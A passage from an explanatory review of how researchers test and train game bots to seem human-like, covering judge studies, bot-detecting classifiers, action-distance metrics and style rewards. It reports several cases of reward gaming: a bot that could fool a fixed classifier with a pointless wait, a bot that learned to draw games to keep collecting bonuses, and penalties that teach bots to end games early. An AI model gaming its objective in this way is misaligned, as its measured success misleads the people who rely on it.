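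The average interval from the groups of 50, 0.44 to 0.63, would fail even with a margin of ten points. The right margin depends on the bot's job. Ten points might be acceptable for a filler bot that other players see for only a few seconds at a time, but too generous for one that plays alongside the same person all evening.

These objections affect the claim that judges cannot tell the reward-shaping bot from a person, but they hardly affect the comparison between bots. Median accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.50, a drop far too large to put down to chance, so the changes did make the bot harder to recognise.

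### What judges look for

Judges also had to explain each choice in their own words. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) had already studied hundreds of such judgements of a bot that passed, and it supplied the starting categories for the 2023 analysis. Two annotators then sorted 395 explanations from the hybrid and reward-shaping studies.

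Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often, in about 40% of the reasons for calling a player human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one not human-like. They also often mentioned whether the player seemed to be heading for a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings, such as by keeping to a path or collecting power-ups. They described human play as smoother, more purposeful and more responsive. A few relied on a general feeling or on how they would have played themselves.

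The mix of reasons judges gave did not differ between the two bots. Milani and colleagues infer that people bring fairly stable beliefs about human movement to the test. These beliefs are more useful to designers, who can turn each one into a penalty, than to judges, because looking for the jerkier player only works while bots are jerkier than people.

The researchers also compared accurate judges, who were right more than 80% of the time, with the rest. Both groups mentioned smoothness about equally often, but accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person, while weaker judges more often took it as a sign of a bot. The weaker judges seem to have believed that an AI would move more perfectly than a person could. That may well be true of a shooting bot with perfect aim, but it was wrong for these navigation bots.

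At least half the judges of the hybrid bot met the 80% mark, compared with roughly a quarter at most for the reward-shaping bot. The accurate judges had therefore watched a jerky bot more often than the other judges had, which may partly explain the difference between the two groups.

In all three studies, neither familiarity with action games nor familiarity with this particular game predicted judges' accuracy, and the two together never explained more than 6% of the variation between judges. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more for judging a full match.

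The camera angle may affect judges' accuracy more than their background does. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite research in which people judged bots more accurately from a third-person view, which shows the character from outside, than from a first-person view through its eyes. The navigation clips all used a third-person view.

### Which question the judges answered

In 2021, judges chose which video was more likely to be human. In 2023, they answered "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" This changed their task from deciding who was controlling the character to judging how realistically it moved.

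Milani and colleagues changed the wording because they wanted characters that would be convincing inside the game's world and did not want to deceive players about who was in control. To check whether judges had understood the wording as intended, the annotators labelled 53 of the explanations by the question each seemed to answer. Forty were unclear, 11 were about how people play video games, and only 2 were clearly about the real world.

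One of the judges who did think about the real world objected that a person who jumped down that far would be badly hurt. Another judge took a brief bump into a wall as a sign that a human player had looked away for a moment. The two standards can conflict over collisions. Under the 2023 wording, a collision makes a character less convincing, and the reward included a penalty for it, but someone looking for the person at the controls can take it as evidence of a human.

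The researchers suspect that they caused some of the confusion by asking judges about their experience with video games before the test. They recommend asking both questions so that judges notice the contrast, or describing the situation judges should imagine.

The old bots did about equally badly under both wordings. Judges' average accuracies were 0.84 and 0.77 in 2021, and the medians were 0.83 in 2023. One would expect this if most judges were answering much the same question each time, although the judges and clips had also changed. The reward-shaping bot passed a test, but the test is weak evidence that it moves as a person would in the real world.

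A playtesting bot should move like a character under a player's control, which includes strafing, a sideways run that players use in combat but people don't use in everyday life. A character in a story should move like the person it represents. Studios need to decide which of these two standards they want. *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025) takes the second further, with a study in which participants watched silent footage from the publisher Ubisoft and rated a character's intelligence and believability. The character looked like a civilian or a soldier and behaved either aggressively or not. In this footage, the same action can suit one character's appearance and clash with another's.

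### Choosing a person or ranking the bots

The form of the question matters as well as its wording. The clearest evidence comes from outside games. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization*, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained programs to open doors, hammer nails, twirl a pen and move a ball with a simulated robot hand. Their own method built its movements from short sequences of actions learned from human demonstrations. Nineteen people then compared videos in two ways.

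In one test, each pair of videos showed a person and a program, and evaluators tried to pick the person. They mistook the best program for the person in 39% of pairs, compared with 24% for the same learning algorithm without the human sequences. In the other test, evaluators chose the more human-like of two videos, and both could show programs. They chose the human demonstrations in 74% of the comparisons that included them and the best program in 71%, which makes the two look almost equal.

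The figures differ because a program's score in the ranking test depends on all its opponents, most of which were programs that looked much less human. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone would mistake the program for a person. A studio can use a ranking to choose between bots, but it needs the direct comparison to find out whether the best one looks human enough.

The 39% result also shows how lenient the interval rule can be. If each evaluator judged the best program once on each of the four tasks, there were 76 judgements, and the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to almost exactly 0.50. The program therefore nearly passed, even though evaluators correctly identified it in about three pairs out of five.

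### Checking the judges first

Judges may fail to recognise a bot because it imitates humans well or because they are poor judges. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, tried to rule out the second explanation in a study of chess. They had connected a language model to a chess engine and trained it, among other things, to predict the moves of human players at a given level.

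Fourteen recruits from university chess clubs, all rated at least 1700, took a screening test of 20 game segments. Ten segments came from games between two people. The other ten came from games between a person and an existing bot, and the judge had to say which side was the bot. Twelve of the 14 met the required 70% accuracy.

In the main test, each judge saw ten segments with five moves by each side, replayed at a fixed three seconds per move. Harini and colleagues left out openings, because players know many by heart, and removed the clock times, because a bot that spends the same time on easy and hard moves would be easy to spot. They report that their model's play passed as human in most trials.

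Other studies would do well to screen their judges too, but this screening seems to have had a loophole. Judges had to choose White or Black when one player was a bot, and the description includes a third option, "Neither", only for segments between two people. If so, a judge could choose "Neither" whenever it was available and guess the rest. That would give 15 right answers out of 20 on average, or 75%, which was also the selected judges' median score. The screening may therefore not show that they could recognise a bot by its chess.

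With the clock removed, judges could assess only whether the moves looked human, whereas an opponent in an online game would also see how long each move took. Five moves give even a strong player little evidence to judge by.

### Asking players after the game

Some researchers let people play against a bot and question the players afterwards. The players don't have to judge the bot while playing, as BotPrize judges had to, and unlike people watching a recording, they can see how the bot responds to them.

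For *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three bots. One was a behaviour tree that followed hand-written rules, one used reinforcement learning alone, and one used a language model to plan and reinforcement learning to carry out the plans. Nine participants chose the combined bot as the most human-like, five chose the bot that used only reinforcement learning, and one chose the behaviour tree. They mentioned opponents that seemed to adapt to them, did several things at once or fetched health when low.

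Competence explains only part of this ranking. The combined bot was the strongest, winning 25.6% of its matches against human teams. But more participants chose the plain reinforcement learning bot as the most human-like than chose the behaviour tree, even though it won only 1.1% of its matches and the behaviour tree won 13.3%. When participants rated each bot separately, none scored above the neutral point for human-likeness.

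*Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (Van Ham, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared players' impressions of a bot with how closely its style matched that of people. Van Ham built a turn-based game in which two players recruit units, compete for gold and try to destroy each other's tower. Each participant played three games against a single type of bot. One type followed fixed rules, and two used reinforcement learning without any human data.

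Van Ham described each player's style by aggressiveness, management of defence and resources, and exploration. The two trained bots were much closer to the human players' styles, with distances of 0.6 and 0.9, than the rule-based bot, with a distance of 3.0. Yet the 27 people who completed all three games did not rate the trained bots as more human-like than the rule-based bot. Across all the games, distance from the human players' styles did not predict the human-likeness rating.

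Opponents that seemed more intelligent or fairer were also rated as more human-like. Van Ham calculated perceived intelligence from answers about whether the opponent was challenging, planned ahead, adapted and avoided being predictable. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of perceived intelligence went with a human-likeness rating 0.59 points higher, and each extra point of perceived fairness with one 0.36 points higher. Together, the two impressions explained about a third of the variation in human-likeness ratings.

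These correlations do not show that making a bot smarter or fairer would make it seem human. The same person gave both answers on the same form, and a player who enjoyed a match may have rated the opponent higher on everything. With only 27 people divided among three bots, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of style.

A plausible explanation for this result is that the three style measures summarise a whole match, whereas an opponent sees individual moves. Van Ham found a hint of this in how often a player attacked an enemy unit when it had the chance. People took 78% of their chances and the rule-based bot took 91%. Every opponent that players rated as unfair had taken more of its chances than the average person, but most opponents that did so were not rated as unfair.

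## Automated judges and behavioural metrics

A studio can't test its bots often if it has to recruit dozens of judges each time. Devlin and colleagues consider it far too expensive to collect human judgements on every version of a bot, since a team may produce a new version after each change to the reward. An automated judge could score thousands of recordings of play overnight.

The simplest automated judges count known faults. The checks used for UT^2, for example, covered whether a bot moved in circles, collided with things, stood still or fell off the map. Experts have to write such rules by hand, and the rules miss any fault the experts leave out. Researchers have therefore tried classifiers, which learn from examples to tell people from bots, and distance metrics, which measure how much a bot's actions differ from recorded human ones.

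### The automated Navigation Turing Test

Devlin and colleagues wanted a classifier that could predict which of two navigation clips people would find more human-like. Human judgements were too scarce to train on, so the researchers kept them for the final check. For training, they labelled each recording by who had really produced it, with y = 1 for a person and y = 0 for a bot. The classifier gives each recording a probability p that a person produced it, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss

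L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The judge's loss is −log p for a human recording and −log(1 − p) for a bot recording, where p is the probability the judge assigns to the recording being human. The loss is near zero when p is close to the correct value, 1 for a human or 0 for a bot, and grows quickly as p moves away from it.

The training data came from 100 recordings of four people playing and 198 of bots. The test clips, which human judges had also watched, came from three other people and from bots saved at a different point in training, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising particular players.

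The researchers tried four kinds of input: the character's position at each step, the video itself, a single picture of the whole path seen from above, and what they called a bar code. To make a bar code, they averaged each video frame down to one line of pixels and stacked the lines into a picture of the whole clip. They built six models in total, one for each of the two kinds of picture and two each for positions and video. Of each pair, one model looked at single moments and the other read short sequences in order.

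| Input | What the model reads | Person against bot | Bot against bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Single moments | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Positions | Sequences | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Video | Single frames | 0.633 | 0.225 |
| Video | Sequences | 0.767 | 0.425 |
| Path from above | One picture | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Bar code | One picture | 0.717 | 0.475 |

The "person against bot" column gives the share of person-bot pairs in which the model picked the real person. In each pair, most human judges had picked the real person, so this figure also measures agreement with the judges. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model agreed with most judges about which of two bots looked more human. Guessing would give 0.5 in both columns. All figures are averages over five training runs.

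The best models, which used only position data, were right on about ten of the twelve pairs that included a person. Devlin and colleagues had expected video to work better because the human judges had watched video, and they suspect that the video models learned accidental details of the training clips. Position data leave out the camera, whose wild swings Milani and colleagues later identified as one of the bots' main faults. A classifier can therefore reach the same verdicts as people from different evidence.

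None of the models could rank the two bots. The best one had an accuracy of 0.525, where guessing would give 0.5. Only eight pairs compared the two bots, and the judges' preference between them depended on which other clips they had seen. A model that scores each clip separately cannot reproduce that dependence. Even so, six models trained on four kinds of input all failed, which suggests a problem with the training and not just with one design.

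### Why a good detector can be a poor measure of progress

Much of the failure comes from the labels. Both bots were labelled 0, so the training data had no information about which one played more like a human. A perfect classifier would give both a score near zero, and any difference between the scores would be accidental.

Suppose that in the toy game with the guard and the painting, every recorded person waits at least once and the bots never wait. A classifier can then separate people from bots perfectly by checking for a wait. Teaching a bot to keep a more human distance from the guard would make it more humanlike without changing its score. The classifier would label the bot human if the designer made it wait once in a corner for no reason, even though its play would be no more like a person's.

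A bot trained by reinforcement learning would probably learn to wait in the corner, which would be reward hacking. Devlin and colleagues recommend against rewarding bots directly with their models' scores, because a bot can learn to exploit a classifier that never changes. The bot may also behave in ways that appeared in neither the human nor the bot recordings, where the classifier's scores mean very little.

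A classifier that no bot can fool is also a bad reward. If it gives every attempt a zero probability of being human, the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) notes that a reward based on the logarithm of that probability then changes the policy arbitrarily. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes how some imitation methods retrain the classifier alongside the bot so that the target isn't fixed.

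Devlin and colleagues suggest letting the classifier interrogate the bot, as Turing's human judge could. In a game, this might mean placing the bot in chosen situations to see how it responds, much as BotPrize judges did when they ran off and waited.

Automated judges are better at judging competence than human-likeness. For *PlaySuite* (2026), six people and several AI models that can watch video rated progress in 60 gameplay recordings on a five-level scale. The people were within one level of each other in 93.0% of comparisons, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was within one level of them in 90.4%. That is a lenient standard on a five-level scale, but the model met it nearly as often as the people did. Judges can assess progress by looking for visible milestones in the game, but they have no agreed list of things to check for human-likeness.

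### Detecting bots in a tactical game

Świechowski and Ślęzak built a classifier for *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, in which two players take turns commanding up to four units each. The bots chose orders by scoring the options, then simulated thousands of continuations to decide how to carry them out.

An earlier classifier for the game used 20 summary figures per match and reached an F1 score of 0.58. The new one used up to 250 successive states of a match and reached 0.92. The input for each state was six map layers, showing features such as obstacles and unit health, and ten running figures for each player, such as damage dealt and grenades used. A version with only the running figures reached 0.88, while one with only the maps reached 0.59, so most of the useful evidence was in the figures and how they changed during the match.

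F1 combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of players labelled human who really are human, and recall is the share of real humans whom the classifier finds. With TP for people correctly labelled human, FP for bots labelled human and FN for people labelled bots,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Świechowski and Ślęzak also calculated F1 with bots as the class to detect, and their 0.92 is the average of the two F1 scores.

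That average makes the classifier look better at recognising people than it was. Its precision for humans was 0.87 and its recall was 0.81, so it missed about one person in five, and its F1 for humans was 0.84. The score for bots must have been close to 1, but bots were easy to find because people took part in fewer than 4% of the 93,195 matches. The improvement from 0.58 may also be partly due to the larger dataset, since the old classifier had learned from only 800 matches.

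Świechowski and Ślęzak hypothesize that the harder it is to make a human-like bot for a game, the easier it is to build a program that tells bots from people. They state the relation the other way round in their conclusion, but their discussion of simple and complex games supports this version. The hypothesis is plausible because a complex game gives a bot more chances to do something no person would.

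The hypothesis needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on detection; otherwise it is nearly true by definition. Detection also depends on the particular bot. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) used a classifier to detect play assisted by a simulated bot. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.964 when the bot learned fastest, and its performance on slower bots varied with how much their play overlapped with people's. The game was the same throughout, so the difference came from the bots. Similarly, people easily recognised the first navigation bots until Milani and colleagues added a few penalties and finer steering. A bot may therefore be easy to detect only because nobody has yet tried hard to make it play like a person.

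Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that studios use a classifier for quality assurance. Developers would improve a bot until it fooled the classifier, retrain the classifier on the new bot, and repeat. Retraining removes the weakness the bot has just exploited, but a studio would still need people to check whether each round had made the bot more convincing or only harder for the classifier to detect.

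### Comparing actions

Distances avoid the question of identity and compare what a bot does with what people did. The simplest measure is the share of human actions matched. Given N recorded situations s and the action a that a person took in each, it averages the probability that the bot gives to the person's action:

match = (1/N) × Σ π(a | s).

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions of actions, P for people and Q for the bot. It uses their average, M = ½(P + Q):

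JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(a) log₂[P(a) / M(a)].

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

The toy game shows what these measures can miss. Suppose a player makes 100 decisions with the guard nearby and 100 with the guard far away, choosing each time to wait or move. A person who waits 80% of the time when the guard is near and 20% when the guard is far waits on half the turns overall.

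A badly timed bot does the reverse, waiting 80% of the time when the guard is far and 20% of the time when the guard is near, so it usually walks into danger. It also waits on half its turns overall, so the divergence between the overall frequencies is zero, which is a perfect score.

Comparing the two situations separately reveals the problem. With the guard near, P is (0.8, 0.2), Q is (0.2, 0.8) and M is (0.5, 0.5). Each KL term is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.28, so the divergence is 0.28. The divergence is also 0.28 with the guard far away.

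The table includes two more bots for comparison. One copies the person's probabilities exactly, and the other always takes the person's more common action. The last column gives playstyle distance, which is explained below.

| Bot | Waits, guard near | Waits, guard far | Actions matched | JSD overall | JSD by situation | Playstyle distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly timed | 20% | 80% | 32% | 0 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
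| Exact copy | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Overall frequencies do not distinguish these three bots. The share of actions matched identifies the badly timed bot but ranks the predictable one above the exact copy. In the master's thesis *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, Rautureau (2026) identifies this as a general flaw of matching: it favours a bot that always makes the most likely choice, and even a person's own policy does not score 100% against itself. A studio that selects bots by this measure will tend to get ones that are more predictable than people.

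*Preference-conditioned Pixel-based AI Agent For Game Testing* (2023) uses overall action frequencies to evaluate a bot that checks games for bugs by imitating expert testers. It compares the distribution of actions in each test with that in all the experts' demonstrations, and counts the test as a success if the divergence is below a set threshold. This can detect that a bot jumps too often, but not that it jumps in the wrong places if the total is right. *JSON-Bag* (2025) calculates the distance in each game state and averages the results, which is safer.

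Two measures can also give conflicting results for a real bot. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) took a network that predicts human chess moves and adapted it to imitate 16 individual champions. When they added a search through possible continuations, the share of the champions' moves that the bot matched fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Yet its divergence from their play also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101, which is an improvement.

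To calculate that divergence, the researchers compressed each pair of positions, before and after a move, to a point on a 15-by-15 grid and compared how often the bot's and the champion's moves fell in each square. Such a coarse grid can put quite different moves in the same square. They also warn that search and compression may have smoothed the distributions, which could account for part of the improvement. The bot still differed from the champion it was imitating by 0.101 on average, as much as the two most similar champions differed from each other. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by only 0.046 on average.

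### Playstyle distance

Players' actions are easy to compare by situation when there are only two situations, but two recordings of a video game almost never contain exactly the same screen. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, trained a neural network to sort screens into about a million categories, so that similar screens would often fall into the same category. They compared players only in the categories that both had visited, usually at least twice.

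In each shared category s, they measured the 2-Wasserstein distance W between the two players' action distributions. This is based on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Playstyle distance averages the results, weighted once by how often player A met each situation and once by how often player B did:

d(A, B) = ½ E_A[W(π_A, π_B | s)] + ½ E_B[W(π_A, π_B | s)].

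In the toy game, matching the badly timed bot's behaviour to the person's requires shifting 0.6 of the probability between waiting and moving. If the two actions are one unit apart, the distance between the bot and the person is √0.6, or about 0.77, in both situations.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the measure could match a new recording to the player who made it. In the racing game TORCS, they used 25 bots that differed in target speed and in the random noise added to their driving. The measure identified the right bot 69.7% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. With six people in another racing game, it identified the right player 93.1% of the time from their use of a speed boost, and over 99% of the time from their cornering, track position or choice of road or grass. Comparing raw screens did no better than guessing. But the researchers had asked each person to keep to one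 style, which probably made the task easier than it would be with ordinary players.

Comparing only shared situations ignores what a bot does where no person goes, such as in a field it has driven into. Rautureau shows that two different policies can even have a distance of zero. Lin (2024) responded in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* with a measure that also accounts for how much the players' situations overlap. It identified styles with over 90% accuracy from fewer than 512 screen-action pairs, less than half a typical game. But Rautureau points out that low overlap doesn't always mean a difference in style, because an opponent or luck can also lead players into different situations.

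These measures show how similarly two players behave, but not whether either seems human, a question Lin and colleagues leave to future work. To answer it, a studio has to choose which human recordings to use for comparison. Averaging many people's play has the same drawback here as in imitation learning. Rautureau found that, in online chess games from 2017, the averaged policy spread its choices over more moves than individual players typically did.

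Rautureau therefore tried to test whether a bot would be an outlier among individual players. The attempt failed because, even with the best settings, the test classified about 59% of real people as outliers. Rautureau blames the available distance measures, which are too inconsistent when a test compares many players at once.

A studio can also check whether its bots vary as people do. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) compared people and a trained bot in the combat game *Bleeding Edge* on three aspects of behaviour. People differed substantially from one another, but the bot's play did not show the same variation, so a match filled with copies of one bot might seem odd even if each copy is convincing.

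### What behaviour leaves out

Rautureau objects to defining human-likeness by behaviour alone, arguing that a program that predicts a person's moves has copied the results of human thought without modelling the thought itself. Research suggests that chess experts consider only three or four moves in a position where more than thirty are legal, and look five or six moves ahead. A program may choose the same move as an expert after examining millions of positions. Rautureau proposes also asking whether a bot is cognitively plausible, meaning that its methods could realistically be compared with what a brain does.

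The thesis also argues that play is social. People cheat, mock their opponents, show mercy and lose on purpose to keep someone happy. Measures that treat a game as a series of separate moves would count a deliberate loss as bad play.

This second argument actually supports measuring more behaviour, because mercy is visible in what a player does if someone looks at the whole match and at who the opponent is. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Is this machine playing?* that a behavioural account can cover much more than the choice of moves. They gave AI coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours, assigned no task, and looked for four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. One agent set up blocks as bowling pins, and another cancelled its own juggling record after finding that its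 catches had not been genuine.

A language model rated these episodes against examples of ordinary human play. In the main runs, the agents' starting instructions described them as curious and easily bored, which may have encouraged playful behaviour. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents experienced any fun. Their criteria capture more of what people mean by playing than a match percentage does, but still describe only what an observer can see.

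The reply to Rautureau is that most studios need a bot only to appear human. *Learning to Play* (2026) criticises the Turing test for measuring whether people think a machine behaves like a person, not whether it behaves intelligently. For a studio making a filler bot, that is the right thing to measure, because the other players never see how the bot chose its move. Rautureau accepts that behavioural definitions are practical and that no conclusive evidence shows human-like behaviour requires human-like thinking.

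The objection has more force for bots that teach or test. Rautureau notes that a pupil can use advice only if it respects the limits of human memory and reasoning, so a good move found by an enormous search may teach very little. For a playtesting bot, matching human behaviour on old levels is only indirect evidence about a new one. If the bot gets stuck for different reasons than people do, it may get stuck in different places than they do on the new level.

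## Writing style into rewards and limits

A studio that measures its bot's style and finds it wrong still has to change the bot. Before a game comes out, studios usually have few recordings of people playing it, so a designer has to specify the style by hand. The methods range from restricting the bot's controls to training a bot whose style a designer can adjust afterwards.

### Limits on the controls

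The simplest method is to handicap the bot by delaying its reactions, adding random error to its aim or capping its actions per minute. AlphaStar, for instance, played *StarCraft II* with a capped action rate.

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed set of limits. The researchers, most of them at Sony, trained a bot for *Horizon Forbidden West*, an adventure game whose heroine, Aloy, fights machines that resemble animals. They gave the bot a "virtual hand" modelled on the way people hold a PlayStation 5 controller. A player's right thumb cannot push the right stick and press a face button at the same moment, so the bot could not either. It could press only one face button and one direction at a time, and it chose an action about five times a second. That still left 315 combinations of buttons, plus the movements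 of the two sticks.

The virtual hand restricted the bot's actions but not the information it received. The bot read the positions and health of its enemies from the game engine, while a player has to judge them from the screen.

Limits also don't determine which of the remaining actions the bot should prefer, since a cautious fighter and a reckless one can have the same physical abilities.

### Rewards for one fixed style

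A designer who wants a cautious bot can reward caution. The total reward then combines a task reward for what the bot should achieve with a style reward for how it should achieve it. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the style reward as considerably harder to write by hand than the task reward.

Milani and colleagues added style rewards to their navigation bot, penalizing collisions and sudden turns. *Stack more levels* (2026) also used style rewards, giving its Mario bots bonuses that produced a killer and a collector. Bots for the fighting game *Blade & Soul* came in aggressive, balanced and defensive versions.

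If the reward covers only the task, the bot may do anything that helps or doesn't hurt its performance. Ubisoft (2022) describes a bot that found its way across a complex map but jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view from side to side. Another bot, in the combat game *For Honor*, learned to run away so it could ambush its opponent.

The amount of style reward matters too. An animation in Microsoft's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* shows a robot walking round two walls to reach a trophy. With only a task reward, the robot passes too close to the wall; with too much style reward, it swings too wide; and with a balance of the two, it takes a more central path.

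Sometimes no balance exists. Suppose the designer of the toy game wants the bot to stop at the painting for six turns, as some people do, and adds a bonus of w for each turn spent there. Every turn also costs 0.01, so a bot that takes the shortest route and stops for k turns earns

0.92 + (w − 0.01) × k.

The bot does best by never stopping if w is below 0.01, and by stopping for as long as the game allows if w is above 0.01. At exactly 0.01, every length of stop is equally good, so no value of w makes a stop of six turns better than every other length.

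In *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) ran into a similar problem with a small turn-based shooter they built at Ubisoft. A team of three heroes has ten turns to destroy five enemies, and the game is a draw if time runs out. The researchers trained seven bots, each with its own fixed reward. One, "Scattered", earned a bonus at the end of every turn for keeping its heroes far apart.

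Scattered kept its heroes almost 18 squares apart on average, on a board 20 squares wide, but it won only 26% of its games and drew 48%. A bot trained only to win won 89%. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues think Scattered learned to draw rather than win because winning would have ended the game and, with it, the bonuses. The ideal plan was to collect bonuses until the last turn and then win, but the bot did not learn to do this consistently.

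A repeated penalty can teach a bot to end the game as soon as possible, even by losing. The designer can change the numbers and retrain the bot, but each training run for this shooter took 15 hours.

### Thresholds in place of weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find good numbers. Their bot had to cross an arena to a goal while meeting three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. In the usual method, the designer subtracts a penalty on every step that breaks a requirement:

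r = r_task − w₁ [not looking] − w₂ [in lava] − w₃ [out of energy],

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. If a weight is too small, the bot ignores the requirement. If it is too large, the bot neglects the goal.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight and trained a new bot for every combination. With the marker alone, all seven bots met the requirement and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the marker and the lava, only 2 of the 49 bots managed both, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 did.

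The researchers then replaced the weights with thresholds. For each requirement k, let J_k(π) be the share of steps on which policy π breaks it, and let d_k be the largest share the designer will accept. For lava, d_k is 0.01. The goal of training is to maximize the expected task reward, J_R(π), while keeping every J_k(π) at or below d_k.

The algorithm combines the task and the thresholds in one quantity, called the Lagrangian:

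L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k [J_k(π) − d_k], with every λ_k ≥ 0.

The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers λ_k to lower it. Each multiplier rises while the bot exceeds the corresponding threshold and falls while the bot is within it, though never below zero. Suppose the bot spends 5% of its time in lava and the threshold is 1%. The excess is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, so the multiplier for lava rises and the penalty for stepping in lava increases. Once the bot is below 1%, the multiplier falls again and the goal has more influence on training. Each λ_k acts as a penalty weight, but the algorithm finds its value during a single training run.

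A threshold is easier to choose than a weight because it describes behavior the designer can picture. A limit of 1% of time spent in lava means the same thing whatever else is in the reward. The right penalty for lava, however, depends on the size of the task reward, how much lava lies between the bot and the goal, and all the other penalties. Adding a requirement can therefore mean that weights that used to work no longer do.

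Thresholds also solve the problem of the painting. The designer can require the bot to spend at least three-sevenths of its turns at the painting, which it can do by stopping there for six turns in a game of fourteen. But the threshold applies to an average over many games, so a bot that skipped the painting in half its games and stopped at it for twelve turns in each of the others would also meet the requirement.

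The method failed when Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once, adding a speed limit and a restriction on jumping. The bot could meet each requirement separately while still reaching the goal. With all five, it learned to obey every rule but never reached the goal, because almost any move towards it broke a rule. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the bot to reach the goal in 99% of games. They then weighted the task reward by the multiplier for this new requirement whenever that was larger than the reward's own weight, which made learning much faster.

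These results are good evidence that thresholds work, but they exaggerate their advantage over penalty weights. The bots in the search for weights trained for 3 million steps, while those with five thresholds trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 failures might have succeeded with more training.

Someone also has to write code that detects each behaviour. A program can easily check whether a character is standing in lava or has a marker in view, but no such check exists for natural movement. A designer who wants it must still choose proxies, such as a limit on time spent in the air.

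### Style as an input

A bot with fixed thresholds or a fixed style reward has one style, so a studio that wants ten styles has to train ten bots. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues avoided this by drawing new reward weights at random from set ranges at the start of each training game. They used the weights to calculate the reward and also gave them to the policy along with the state of the board, so the policy π(a | s) became π(a | s, w), where w is the list of weights. After training, a designer can enter any weights and see the corresponding style immediately.

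The researchers compared this adjustable bot with the seven fixed ones over 500 games per style. The adjustable bot took 15 hours to train, while the seven fixed bots took 105 hours in total.

| Style | What shows the style | Fixed bot | Adjustable bot | Wins, fixed | Wins, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Stabs per game | 13.8 | 13.7 | 53% | 45% |
| Sniper | Shots per game | 12.2 | 12.4 | 77% | 67% |
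| Grouped | Distance between heroes | 3.0 | 4.8 | 44% | 72% |
| Scattered | Distance between heroes | 17.9 | 16.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Safe | Own health lost | 63% | 50% | 61% | 88% |
| Damage | Enemy health lost | 93% | 97% | 75% | 82% |
| Win only | – | – | – | 89% | 92% |

The adjustable bot won more often in five of the seven rows. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest that it learned the value of winning from games where winning carried a high weight, and could use that knowledge in games where style mattered more. In the Grouped and Scattered styles, though, part of the gain may come from following the style less closely. The adjustable Grouped team stood 4.8 squares apart instead of 3.0, which probably left it freer to fight. In the Safe style, the adjustable bot lost less health and also won more games, so its gain did not come from following the style less closely.

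The same study included a Contact bot with hand-written rules, of the kind studios commonly use for automated testing. It preferred the knife, as intended, but won only 21% of its games.

With an adjustable bot, the designer still has to find weights that produce a particular style. Trying a new setting takes minutes instead of hours, but the researchers say they had not solved how to choose the weight ranges before training or how to pick values within them that produce human-like play.

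### Coachable bots in commercial games

Capobianco and colleagues applied the same idea to two large commercial games, *Horizon Forbidden West* and the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. In a given state s, a bot that takes action a receives the reward

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + Σ θ_i × r_style_i(s, a).

Each style weight θ_i sets how strongly the reward encourages style i, and the policy receives this weight as input. A negative weight discourages the style. The task reward never changes, so the bot always has some incentive to win.

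In *Horizon*, the task reward favoured damaging the enemy and penalised dying or leaving the combat area. There were 18 style weights: one for melee combat (close-range fighting with a spear), one for traps, six for individual weapons, seven for elemental effects such as fire or frost, and three for removing particular kinds of machine parts. The researchers also counted a default style, in which all weights were zero, and "No Skykiller", in which a negative weight discouraged the weapon the bot used most.

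Many of these styles conflict, since nobody can fight mainly with a spear and mainly with a bow. In 87% of training fights, the researchers therefore activated only one style, giving one randomly chosen weight a random value from its range and setting the other 17 to zero. In another 10%, all 18 weights took random values, and in the remaining 3% all were zero. When the researchers drew all the weights at random in every fight, the bot performed much worse. It also did worse when the active weight always had the same value, even though the test used that value, so varying the value seems to have helped the bot learn.

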